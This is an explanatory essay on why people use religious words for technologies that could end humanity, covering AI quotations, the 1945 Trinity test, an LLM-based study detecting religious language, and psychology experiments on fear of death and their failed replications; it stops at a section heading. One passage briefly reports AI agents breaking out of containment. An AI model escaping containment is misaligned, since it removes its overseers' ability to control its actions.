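# Why people use religious language about technologies that could end humanity

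## What counts as religious language, and who uses it about AI

People often use religious language to discuss technologies that could destroy or transform humanity. They speak of gods, demons, prophets, salvation and the end of the world, though many of them hold no religious belief. Witnesses to the first atomic bombs spoke this way in 1945. The main case today is artificial intelligence, where the people who build the systems, the people who warn against them and the people who think both groups are deluded all use the same vocabulary. Religious language here includes single words and story patterns, such as a fall, a judgement or a promised new world, whether or not the speaker believes in them.

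The secular term for the danger is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Much of the worry about AI concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fortune (2025) defined as a system that matches an individual human at most cognitive tasks. Companies have adopted the word "superintelligence" to describe their goal. Meta rebranded its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, cofounded a startup called Safe Superintelligence.

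Other terms come from religion or the study of it. Eschatology is a doctrine about the final events and purpose of history. An apocalypse, in the ancient religious sense, is the end of the present world that reveals or completes a divine order; in the common modern sense, it is any world-ending disaster. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse*, an Associated Press article that the National Catholic Reporter carried on 3 September, traced the word to the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation", and noted that ancient Jews and Christians found encouragement in such visions during persecution. Millenarian belief expects an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually with a perfect age to follow. According to an essay from Just Tech, a programme of the US Social Science Research Council, some scholars use "millenarianism" only for the violent version and "millennialism" for a more peaceful one.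 A forecast that people will merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent is apocalyptic in the ancient sense, while a forecast of extinction with nothing afterwards is apocalyptic only in the modern one.

### Four uses of the same words

Some speakers mean religious language literally. The Vatican released *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), on 25 May 2026. Leo XIV (2026) opens it by describing humanity as "created by God in all its grandeur" and as facing a choice whether to construct "a new Tower of Babel". Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) interpreted the tower as a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and weakens truth. Even a pope's opening sentence therefore mixes literal and figurative language, since it states doctrine about creation and also uses the tower as an image that a reader without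 faith can follow.

A secular speaker can also use religious language literally. Fauria reports that Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who has predicted since the 1990s that humans will merge with technology, eventually answered "Yes" when asked whether AI was his religion. He explained that thoughts about the future of technology shape his attitude to being alive and to what he does, so "religion" here means a source of purpose, without a god or worship.

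Metaphorical uses of religious language get the most attention, and the Associated Press article contains the best-known collection of them. Three of the article's quotations are worth checking against their fuller versions.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found deep learning and left Google in 2023, told Fauria, "It really is godlike." The article quotes this sentence on its own, after a remark about the growing power of AI and the money behind it. "It" clearly means AI, but whether Hinton meant present or future systems is harder to tell. The sentence plainly compares AI to a god, so it counts as a religious metaphor. The companion list of quotations, in the version The Independent ran as *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, omits it. That list instead quotes Hinton predicting trouble for religion if humans create other thinking beings, which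 is more a statement about religion than a religious statement about AI.

While discussing fundraising in a Financial Times interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT and the company's other offerings were channels into "our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*). The interview dates from November 2023 (Slashdot, *OpenAI Expects 'To Raise a Lot More Over Time' From Microsoft*). The phrase is not clearly religious, since it refers to magic rather than God, and "the sky" may owe as much to cloud computing as to heaven.

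The third quotation criticizes religious talk about AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that when people in the industry talk about one true AI, "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to hear your talk about an AI 'God'* (2024) places the remark in a June 2024 interview with the YouTuber Kane Sutter and treats it as criticism. The surrounding words, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI*, make this clear. Zuckerberg called such talk "a pretty big turnoff" and added "that's just not what we're doing". Fauria's article does present Zuckerberg as someone who doesn't share the belief, but the bare list omits that context, and a reader could easily take the line for his own view of AI.

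A more recent metaphor is easier to put in literal terms. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a blog post of 15 September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true". The prophecies he meant were AI agents that break out of containment and AI solutions to major mathematical problems, so "predictions" would have carried the same information.

Three weeks later, Aaronson (2026) punned on "apocalypse" in the title of *The Mathocalypse*, a post about OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in one day. One result was a proof of a conjecture on which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years, and the post opens with their nine-year-old son taunting her about it. The pun is a lighthearted way of describing a real loss. A documentary that Aaronson (2026) reviewed in *Archive for March, 2026* also has a pun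 in its subtitle, *How I Became An Apocaloptimist*, but it is a serious film about whether children now alive will reach adulthood.

Some writers apply religious words to other people as an accusation. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, cites as evidence Elon Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036". The prediction contains no religious words, but Kahn reads it as an eschatology, a vision of the lion lying down with the lamb. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, calls the other side "worshippers of machines", and O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, puts the word "prophets" in quotation marks when referring to the industry.

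Insiders make the accusation too. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped lead the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, told Fauria that the race among some companies was "the pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". In the same interview, he also treated religion as a source of wisdom, turning to religious texts and Greek myths for stories in which humans play god and suffer for it.

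### Why the language is hard to measure

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology at Knox College, began noticing apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s and published a book on it in 2010. "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere," Geraci told Fauria. This is an informed impression, but measuring the trend would require deciding what counts as religious language, and the Associated Press list shows how awkward that is. Three of its eight quotations contain no religious word: Kurzweil on becoming a million times more powerful, Altman on humans ceasing to be the smartest thing on the planet, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the defeat of most diseases. If they count, it is because they follow a religious story pattern. Some of the religious words in the main article are also the reporter's own, including the comparison of Hinton to "a modern-day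 prophet".

Tone is no easier to detect. In November 2026, Aaronson (2026) ironically used a belittling 2021 name for language models in a headline about one of their greatest successes, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many people on social media took the insult at face value and protested. The joke was not religious, but if readers miss irony that obvious, a researcher sorting thousands of short posts into "metaphor" and "joke" will misclassify many of them.

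The closest thing to a large-scale test is a study of language about climate change. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse*, Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues (2025) collected more than 880,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental organisations. Four were secular, such as Greenpeace, and five were religious or spiritual, such as Christian Climate Action. They searched the sentences for religious language in two ways.

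The researchers identified religious language in two ways. The first used a word tree, a branching list of terms compiled from two handbooks on religion and ecology and arranged by tradition. Any sentence with a listed term counted as religious. After early trials, they removed words such as "love" and "hope" because these kept catching ordinary sentences. For the second, they gave each sentence, on its own, to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and asked for a yes or no with a reason. They did not define religious language for the models but told them to ignore purely descriptive mentions, such as a reference to the traditional name for some of St Paul's letters.

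| Share of sentences labelled religious | Word tree | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular organisations | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Religious organisations | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| All | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The tree and GPT-4o mini gave the same label to 98.0% of all sentences, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost every sentence about farmland or fishing is non-religious by any standard. In the secular texts, the tree flagged 1.5% of sentences as religious, GPT-4o mini flagged 0.4%, and the two disagreed on 1.5%. These published percentages imply that both flagged the same sentence only about 0.2% of the time. So they agreed on roughly one in eight of the secular sentences that at least one of them called religious, allowing for rounding. For the religious organisations, the figure is close to half. Agreement is therefore worst for secular speakers, who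 produce much of the talk about AI.

Words whose religious sense has faded explain part of the gap. The tree labelled a Greenpeace sentence about farmland "devoted to raising animals" as religious, along with a mention of an "ancient fishing ritual", but neither model labelled either one religious. The tree also missed religious language that contained no keyword, such as a line from Psalm 121, "where does my help come from?", which both models labelled religious.

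The models disagreed about metaphors. GPT-4o mini labelled "the altar of our greed" religious and Llama did not, while only Llama labelled "groans of creation", an echo of Paul's letter to the Romans, religious. In both cases, the output of the model that rejected the phrase gave metaphor as the reason. "Mother Earth" appeared in 1,229 sentences. The tree counted all of them as religious, GPT-4o mini about 34% and Llama about 37%. Some of this is noise. One sentence about Mother Earth's heartbeat occurred twelve times, word for word, and GPT-4o mini labelled it religious twice and Llama seven times.

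Both models are well behind those of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably contradict itself less, but the definition of religious language would still be unsettled. Beijen and colleagues set out the rival views. The philosopher Michael Scott defines religious language as language about supernatural beings, their acts and supernatural states of affairs, such as God, miracles and heaven. Victoria Harrison holds that no word is religious in itself, and that whether a sentence is religious depends mainly on its context or purpose. A word tree suits Scott's view better than Harrison's. The models could not apply Harrison's view properly either, because they were given one sentence at a time. Nobody had labelled the sentences beforehand, so the study cannot establish which method was right.

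Counting religious words in AI talk would have the same problem. The count would include Zuckerberg's remark, which rejects the idea of building God, and Kahn's essay, which describes technologists from outside, but it could well miss Altman's remark. Beijen and colleagues distinguish religious categories that observers impose on a movement, such as "cult" or "messiah", from religious language that the participants use themselves. Anyone who claims that AI discourse is becoming more religious needs to specify which of these has grown.

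### The question

People can also describe AI and its risks in non-religious terms. Engineers talk about failure modes, safety margins and containment, doctors talk about contagion and prognosis, and insurers multiply the probability of a loss by its size. When researchers asked members of the US public for metaphors for AI in *From tools to thieves* (2025), the answers included dogs, maids and fairy godmothers.

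People inside the AI companies also use plain words, even for the worst outcome. In a public statement on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed the warning and put the odds of extinction this decade above ten percent, as Gilman (2026) recounts in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Hubinger stated the risk as a probability, though a critic whom Gilman cites thought the number had no basis. Here the religious language came from commentators. Gilman's title is a joking version of an old taunt against people who try to build heaven on earth, and Solnit quoted Coxon's statement under a headline about worshippers.

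The question is why people use religious language to describe technologies that could end humanity, when they could use words from engineering, medicine or insurance. There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true of the same speaker.

1. Religious words ease the fear of death and of losing control.
2. No other words fit something so vast and powerful.
3. The stories that people tell about the end of the world are an inheritance from religion, and the words come with them.
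4. Speakers choose the words for their effect, to persuade an audience or to discredit an opponent.

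## How people spoke about the atomic bomb in 1945

The first atomic explosion took place at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, on an air base in the New Mexico desert. The test, code-named Trinity, was the work of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. Major General Leslie Groves ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos. Witnesses left many religious descriptions of the explosion, some written the same week and others years later. Only the early ones are good evidence of how people reacted on the spot. Oppenheimer's "I am become death", the most famous line, was not published until late 1948, after Hiroshima and three years of public argument about the bomb.

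### Written within days

The richest early source is *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Groves, 1945), a report to Henry Stimson that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Groves & Farrell Watching Trinity*, dates to 18 July. It includes a long statement by Groves's deputy, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, who watched the test with Oppenheimer from a shelter 10,000 yards from the bomb. Farrell wrote that the roar "warned of doomsday" and made the witnesses feel that "we puny things were blasphemous" to tamper with forces reserved to the Almighty. He used a line from Mark's gospel, "Lord, I believe; help Thou mine unbelief", to describe how the scientists waited beforehand, trusting their calculations but still half doubting that the bomb would go off. He also used secular adjectives, including "magnificent" and "stupendous", but concluded that "Words are inadequate tools"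 for describing the explosion to people who had not been there.

Farrell also wrote that most of those present, "Christian, Jew and Atheist", had prayed. Oppenheimer doubted this when he discussed the account with Cahn in an interview for the Saturday Evening Post, *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Oppenheimer and Cahn, 1960). He accepted "a sense of awe" but would not call it a religious experience "in that company". He pointed out that Farrell was a practising Catholic, and said that men such as George Kistiakowsky, Robert Bacher and James Conant would not have reacted that way. Oppenheimer also remembered Farrell beginning to work up the material on the drive back to base camp.

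Farrell is a better witness to his own feelings than to everybody else's. Oppenheimer was relying on a memory almost fifteen years old, and at least two of the three examples are shaky. *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces notes signed on 17 July by Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project. Conant described a sky full of white light "like the end of the world". He meant this almost literally, because for an instant he thought that the bomb had started a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere, a possibility that the physicists had once discussed. This is an apocalypse only in the modern sense, with no god or judgement, and Conant's idea of it came from physics.

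Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the bomb's explosives, described the test in both religious and plain language. William Laurence, the New York Times reporter attached to the project, quoted him comparing it to doomsday in the 1946 book *Dawn Over Zero*. The Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025) reprinted a recollection in which Kistiakowsky said only that the physicists had seemed to be exaggerating beforehand, and added, "Well, I was wrong."

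The physicist Ernest Lawrence, who watched from 27 miles away, wrote a note aboard an aeroplane soon afterwards, and Groves enclosed it with the memorandum. In it, Lawrence described "a hushed murmuring bordering on reverence" among the spectators, compared the shock wave to a giant firecracker and to a 37 mm gun, and expressed amazement that the calculations had been so exact. Groves thought of Blondin, the acrobat who crossed Niagara Falls on a tightrope. Of the four early writers (Farrell, Conant, Lawrence and Groves), only Farrell mentioned God.

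President Truman heard Farrell's words before he wrote his own. Stimson read the whole memorandum aloud to him on 21 July at the Potsdam conference in Germany, according to Stimson's diary, which the memorandum's editors quote. Four days later, Truman (1945), in *Personal diary, July 25, 1945*, wrote that the bomb might be "the fire destruction prophesied in the Euphrates Valley Era", after Noah and the Ark. The next lines describe a crater 1,200 feet wide, a steel tower knocked over half a mile away and men knocked down at 10,000 yards, all of which appear in Groves's memorandum. Truman was therefore reacting to a report that had already mentioned doomsday and the Almighty. The Noah image is his own, though, and may be a hazy memory of the Second Letter of Peter, which sets a coming fire beside the flood. The entry was private until a historian and an archivist found the diary in 1979 and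 American Heritage (1980) published it.

### Remembered afterwards

Oppenheimer chose the name "Trinity" before the explosion, so the name was not a response to the blast. His explanations date from the 1960s. He told Cahn that the name "doesn't really mean anything" and came from two poems by John Donne, one in which death touches resurrection and one addressed to a "three personed God". Groves also asked him about it in 1962. *Plutonium and poetry* (Templeton, 2021) quotes his reply, which names the same two poems and ends, "Beyond this, I have no clues whatever." The source of the name is plainly religious, but Oppenheimer took it from poetry and did not claim to mean anything by it.

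Oppenheimer's line about death comes from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which Prince Arjuna does not want to fight a war against his relatives and teachers. The god Krishna argues that duty requires it, then appears in a terrifying divine form and says he is death, or "time" in many translations. Wellerstein (2014), in *Oppenheimer and the Gita*, argues that Oppenheimer is Arjuna in this story, the frightened human who looks on, and that the bomb is the destroyer, although people often hear the quotation as a boast.

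*The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Hijiya, 2000) traces when Oppenheimer's line from the Bhagavad Gita first appeared. Laurence interviewed Oppenheimer within hours of the test, but his September 1945 story quoted only the word "terrifying", and his book *Dawn Over Zero* also left the line out. The earliest printed version Hijiya found is in Time magazine of 8 November 1948. Laurence included the line in a 1959 book and claimed he had never forgotten the shock of hearing it. The familiar film clip dates from 1965. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who was at the test, remembered him saying only "it worked". According to Contingent Magazine, others who were there did not recall the Gita line either, although Oppenheimer usually claimed only to have thought it, not said it aloud.

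Oppenheimer gave a different account in the 1960 interview. He told Cahn that the line came to mind as the desert lit up with golden light. He also said that the Gita has thirty chapters, though it has eighteen, and that a student at Berkeley had once compared the verse to how a young man feels at the wheel of a powerful car.

None of this proves that Oppenheimer made the story up. He had studied Sanskrit since 1933 and had quoted the Gita at a memorial service for President Roosevelt at Los Alamos in April 1945, so it would not be surprising if he thought of the book during the test three months later. But we can't tell from the records whether he thought of the line when he saw the explosion or came to associate it with the test later, so an argument that people used religious language spontaneously should not rest on his story.

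Oppenheimer's other famous religious phrase is reliably dated, but it comes from a lecture he gave in November 1947, two years after the bombings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted the lecture the following March. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, wrote that "in some sort of crude sense" the physicists "have known sin", and that they could not lose this knowledge. The pairing of sin and knowledge recalls the story of Eden. Oppenheimer had prepared the sentence for an audience, and it was about the physicists' responsibility for weapons that had by then destroyed two cities. It is evidence of how a scientist talked about guilt, and has little to do with the sight of the fireball. It was one sentence in a long lecture about the scientific way of life, but Time quoted it near the top of an article headlined *Expiation* (1948), another religious word.

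Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who ran the test, is supposed to have told Oppenheimer afterwards, "Now we are all sons of bitches." The evidence for this remark is also late, though writers like to present it as the blunt, honest alternative to the Gita line. According to *Trinity at 70* (Wellerstein, 2015), it became widely known through a 1965 book by Lansing Lamont that contained many errors. Bainbridge confirmed the remark in a letter to Oppenheimer, who replied in 1966 that he had forgotten the words until the book reminded him.

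In the letter, Bainbridge wrote that later generations would forget the aim of shortening the war and see "an unspeakable weapon" made by "unfeeling people", and that everyone who had contributed must share any condemnation of it. This is close to what Oppenheimer meant by sin, though Bainbridge used no religious vocabulary.

### Bets and measurements

Some of the scientists joked. In a 1962 memoir, Groves recalled being annoyed with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who offered on the evening before the test to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Conant's notes from the time partly support this story. He wrote that someone had "jokingly referred to" atmospheric ignition a few minutes before the blast, but he didn't name Fermi or mention a bet. Wellerstein adds that the physicists knew ignition was impossible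 and had taken it less seriously than later accounts suggest. Even so, Conant, who had just heard the joke, believed for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

A separate betting pool on the size of the explosion is better documented. Entry cost a dollar. The physicist Norman Ramsey bet on zero, Oppenheimer on the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, and Edward Teller on 45,000 tons. Isidor Rabi arrived late and took 18,000 because it was the only figure left. His bet came closest.

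Fermi also measured the blast with scraps of paper. Oppenheimer explained to Cahn that the shock wave pushes falling paper sideways, and the distance it moves indicates the strength of the blast. Fermi had worked out the calibration in advance and got 10,000 tons, within a factor of two of the right answer. In his memorandum, Groves estimated the energy at 15,000 to 20,000 tons or more and reported that a four-inch iron pipe, set in concrete 1,500 feet from the tower, had disappeared. The cloud had risen to 41,000 feet and dropped small amounts of radioactive material as much as 120 miles away. Groves's language was entirely secular but about as alarming as anything in Farrell's statement when he wrote, "I no longer consider the Pentagon a safe shelter."

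### How the language reached the public

The public first read about Trinity in a press release that the War Department (1945) issued on the day of the Hiroshima bombing. It included Farrell's words about doomsday and blasphemy but left out the line from Mark and the phrase "Christian, Jew and Atheist". Someone had also changed Groves's "complete silence" before the blast to "complete awesome silence". The release opens with "Darkening heavens" and describes rain and lightning up to zero hour, although Groves says further down that the rain had stopped by four o'clock. Farrell's religious words were genuine, but officials chose which of them to publish and made the scene more dramatic.

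Truman's statement of the same day described the bomb as a harnessing of the "basic power of the universe" and gave thanks to Providence that Germany had not built one. Officials drafted it before Truman left for Potsdam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006), so drafting began before anyone had seen an atomic explosion. Three days later, Truman went further in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (1945). He said, "We thank God that it has come to us", and prayed for guidance to use the bomb in God's ways and for God's purposes. Time's *For the Future* put the audience at 41.5 million. His words were literal prayer of a kind that wartime audiences knew well, unlike Farrell's simile of doomsday.

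Newspapers and songwriters could draw on images of atomic doomsday and of an atomic golden age that had circulated since the early years of research on radioactivity, as the historian Spencer Weart showed in *Nuclear Fear* (1988). Paul Boyer collects examples from after Hiroshima in *When Time Shall Be No More*, a history of prophecy belief in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer called atomic energy for war the "New Beast of Apocalypse". In "Atomic Power", a country hit in 1945, Fred Kirby sang of brimstone from heaven and said the mighty hand of God had given people this energy. Boyer's examples show that such imagery was easy to find, but not what share of public talk it made up.

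Some Christians meant their religious language about the bomb literally. They already expected the earth to burn. A verse in Second Peter foretells that the heavens will pass away "with a great noise" and the elements will "melt with fervent heat". According to an interview that PBS published, believers were finding such passages "almost within hours" of the news and concluding that they now knew how the prophecy could come about.

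Hendley (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb in God's Prophetic Plan*, preached on 2 Peter 3 at a Baptist church on 26 August, less than two weeks after Japan's surrender, because someone had written in to ask about the bomb. Another preacher, Wilbur Smith, gave a sermon on the chapter that sold many thousands of copies as a pamphlet, according to a 1951 discussion at the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christian scientists. In December 1945, a New Zealand newspaper printed a letter signed "Student" (1945) that matched the Greek of a verse in the chapter to the features of an atomic bomb, including the whistle of its fall, and asked whether Peter had meant the destruction of the universe by atomic forces.

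In 1945 people used religious language about a danger that they could also state in tons of TNT. The preachers and Farrell could mean different things by "doomsday", but they were talking about a real weapon. Groves's engineers had measured its crater and fallout within days. Jennifer Keene, introducing the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), writes that 80,000 people were killed at once in Hiroshima and 35,000 died in Nagasaki, where the bomb used the design tested at Trinity.

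## First explanation: religious words ease fear of death and loss of control

The simplest explanation is that people who use religious language about the bomb or AI are frightened, and the language eases their fear. Believers have long turned to religion when facing death or helplessness. Someone who thinks that everybody may soon die has reason to want the same comfort, and might use religious words without being religious. Social psychology has two theories of how this could work, terror management theory for the fear of death and compensatory control theory for the feeling of powerlessness. Both seemed to have strong experimental support, but the evidence weakened when researchers repeated the key experiments with far more people.

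### Why extinction should be worse than dying

Terror management theory grew out of the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose book *The Denial of Death* won a Pulitzer Prize in 1974. Academics at the time mostly dismissed his ideas as speculative or untestable. In *Tales from the Crypt*, Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998) describe coming across Becker's books in 1980 and setting out to turn his ideas into a theory they could test.

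They start from the fact that humans want to stay alive, as all animals do, but are clever enough to know that they will die, possibly at any moment and for reasons they cannot foresee. People who thought about this constantly would be too terrified to function. Cultures protect people from this terror with worldviews, shared beliefs about where the universe came from, how to live and what happens after death. A worldview may promise literal immortality, such as heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic immortality, through works or a fortune that outlast the person. The promise applies only to people who meet the culture's standards, so everyone also needs to feel like a valuable member of a meaningful universe.

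Nobody can prove that a worldview is true, and meeting people who believe something else makes it harder to trust. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend their own worldview more fiercely, for instance by punishing those who flout it. Solomon and colleagues also argue that every worldview depends on faith, which makes all of them "fundamentally religious". Their examples include the officially atheist Communists who came to bow to Lenin in a glass tomb. This definition of "religious" is very broad. It would also cover an engineer's trust in safety margins, and it does not explain why the engineer would call a machine a god.

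The theory concerns the individual's own death, but extinction should be more threatening because it also destroys what people hope to leave behind. A physicist who dies usually leaves children, students and published results. *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) says that symbolic immortality comes from "permanent contributions to the death-transcending culture", but extinction would end that culture, along with the children and students. That leaves only literal immortality, or a story in which the end of this world is the start of another, such as an apocalypse in the ancient religious sense. If this reasoning is right, talk of extinction should push people towards religious language more than talk of ordinary death does, and it should affect secular people most, because they had no belief in heaven to comfort them.

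Ray Kurzweil fits the theory well, since the merger with machines that he predicts could amount to literal immortality without a god.

### Wanting somebody to be in charge

People also like to feel that they can influence what happens to them. According to compensatory control theory, those who lose that feeling make up for it by believing more strongly that an outside power is in control, such as a government or an intervening God. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a devout Catholic who prays for a sick son.

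In the classic experiment, published in 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues asked participants to recall an event that had either strengthened or weakened their sense of control, then to rate their belief in a controlling God. Belief was stronger among those who had recalled a lack of control. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked about God as a creator instead, so participants seem to have wanted order rather than just any comforting religious idea.

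That result helps explain how religious language could comfort people even when it was frightening, as in Farrell's talk of doomsday and blasphemy after the Trinity test. An angry god is at least in charge, and people can beg a god for mercy, which they can't do with a chain reaction. Truman's radio broadcast fits this explanation more easily. He thanked God that the bomb "has come to us", which presented the outcome of a weapons programme as the decision of someone trustworthy. Most people today have no say in what AI companies build, which gives them a similar motive to see a plan or a destiny in it.

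### What reminders of death do to belief

Rosenblatt and colleagues ran the first terror management experiments. They gave 22 municipal judges a packet of questionnaires, supposedly for a study of personality and bond decisions. Half the judges also had to write about what would happen to them as they physically died and what emotions the thought aroused. Psychologists call the resulting state mortality salience. Every judge then read the file of a woman accused of prostitution and set her bond, the sum that would let her out of jail before trial. Judges who had written about death set an average bond of $455, compared with an average of $50 for the others. The two groups did not differ on a mood questionnaire.

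A second experiment, with students, showed that the effect depended on what people already thought of prostitution. Among those who disapproved of it, the average bond was $414 after the death questions and $78 without them. Among more tolerant students, the averages hardly differed ($146 and $118). Thinking about death seemed to make people more attached to the values they already had, which suggests that it would make atheists more committed to atheism.

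Studies have given mixed results on whether thoughts of death make people more religious. Cognition and Culture's *What explains foxhole theism?* cites an experiment by Tracy and colleagues in which reminders of death made people more willing to accept creationist accounts and reject evolution, whatever their religion or lack of one. In contrast, The Aquila Report's *Do Atheists Have Deathbed Conversions?* describes a study by researchers from three countries in which thoughts of death led participants to reaffirm whatever belief system gave their lives meaning, which for atheists was not religion.

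One way to reconcile these findings is to separate what people say they believe from what comes to mind automatically. In *Foxhole atheism, revisited*, Jong, Halberstadt and Bluemke used questionnaires alongside timed tasks such as an implicit association test, in which participants sort words as fast as they can. Researchers treat faster sorting as a sign that a person links the paired ideas. *Scaring the bejesus into people* (2012), a thesis on the same question, found that after thinking about death, people openly defended their existing worldview, but implicit religious belief rose for everyone, including those who reported no religion.

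This is the best available evidence linking fear to secular speakers' use of religious vocabulary. Someone who identifies as an atheist but feels slightly drawn towards God when thinking about death might well describe AI as "godlike". However, participants in these studies did not have to describe anything, and a faster keypress is weak evidence of belief. It may only show that people associate religion with death, as anyone who has attended a few funerals would.

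Some evidence also suggests that religious belief eases fear of death. *No Atheists in Foxholes* (2012) reports that evidence for an afterlife softened the effects of death reminders in atheists. *Testing the causal relationship between religious belief and death anxiety*, by Jackson, Jong and colleagues, concludes that religious beliefs can relieve death anxiety by offering both symbolic and literal immortality. But the comfort in these studies came from believing something, or at least taking it seriously, and a person who calls AI a god as a figure of speech does not come to believe in an afterlife by doing so.

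### What secular people turn to

In *Scientific faith* (2013), Farias, Newheiser and colleagues tested whether belief in science could comfort people without religion in the way that religion can comfort believers. They wrote ten statements, such as "The scientific method is the only reliable path to knowledge", for participants to rate from 1 to 6. Their first study compared 52 rowers who were about 40 minutes from a race with 48 rowers at a training session. The racing group felt more stressed and averaged 4.03 on belief in science, against 3.54 for the training group. In the second study, 60 staff and students at two British universities wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death averaged 3.94, against 3.41 for the others. Both groups were equally religious.

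Neither study is strong. The researchers did not randomly assign rowers to race or train, and the second study was small. Its result for belief in science was statistically significant, but a combined test of that belief and the belief that genes and environment determine behaviour fell just short of significance. Farias and colleagues also point out that they did not check whether believing in science then made anyone less anxious.

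If the finding is right, it counts against the idea that fear makes secular people sound religious. It suggests that a frightened AI researcher would talk more about probabilities and failure modes and less about gods, much as Evan Hubinger did when he gave a numerical estimate of the chance of extinction. One of the ten statements, a line from the astronomer Carl Sagan, does contain religious vocabulary: "In a demon-haunted world, science is a candle in the dark." But the researchers averaged all ten answers, so the results do not show whether its religious wording had any special appeal after people thought about death.

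### Repeating the experiments with more people

Twenty-one laboratories jointly tried to repeat a well-known terror management experiment from 1994. In the original study, Americans imagined either their own death or watching television, and those who imagined death then expressed more pro-American views. Some laboratories followed a procedure approved by experts on the theory, and others designed their own. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, reported no effect with either approach among 2,220 participants. They concluded that the original result was a false positive, or that it depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist.

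The final version, published in 2022, used stricter rules about whom to include and covered 1,550 people in 17 laboratories. Lakens (2022) reports that the groups differed by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval -0.03 to 0.17) and argues that an effect this small is not worth studying.

Defenders of the theory objected to the analysis. In 2020, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, pointed out that the project's plan called for at least 40 people per condition in each laboratory. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then reanalysed the data in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, using 45 sets of inclusion rules. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does.

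With 2,211 people included, the data favoured "no effect" over a uniform positive effect by about 10 to 1. Under the defenders' rules, the sample shrank to between 225 and 699 people, depending on how strictly the analysts also selected for American identity. The Bayes factors then ranged from about 2 to 1 against the effect to 1.3 to 1 in favour, which is close to no evidence. Across all 45 versions of the analysis, only two favoured an effect, by 1.5 and 1.7 to 1. The defenders' complaint about the original analysis is therefore fair, but their rules leave too little data to support the theory.

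Other attempts to reproduce the effect have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports one whose plan was registered in advance. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five studies meant to reproduce the basic effect and then build on it, but none found the effect.

A large replication did succeed, but it tested an earlier step in the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries write about death or dental pain. Some of the students then filled in the missing letters in 25 words, six of which could be completed as words related to death. "COFF _ _", for example, could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death completed on average 0.17 more of the six as death-related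 words than those who had written about dental pain. So the writing task does put death in people's minds, but only a little.

Terror management researchers usually have participants do something else for a few minutes before measuring worldview defence, because they think people first suppress thoughts of death, which then rebound. But Rife and colleagues found that death-related words came most easily straight after the writing task, which contradicts this assumption. A commentary, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, warns that ignoring this contradiction "trends toward degenerative science". The students also took part during the first year or so of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people in both groups may already have been thinking about death.

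### How much of the older evidence survives

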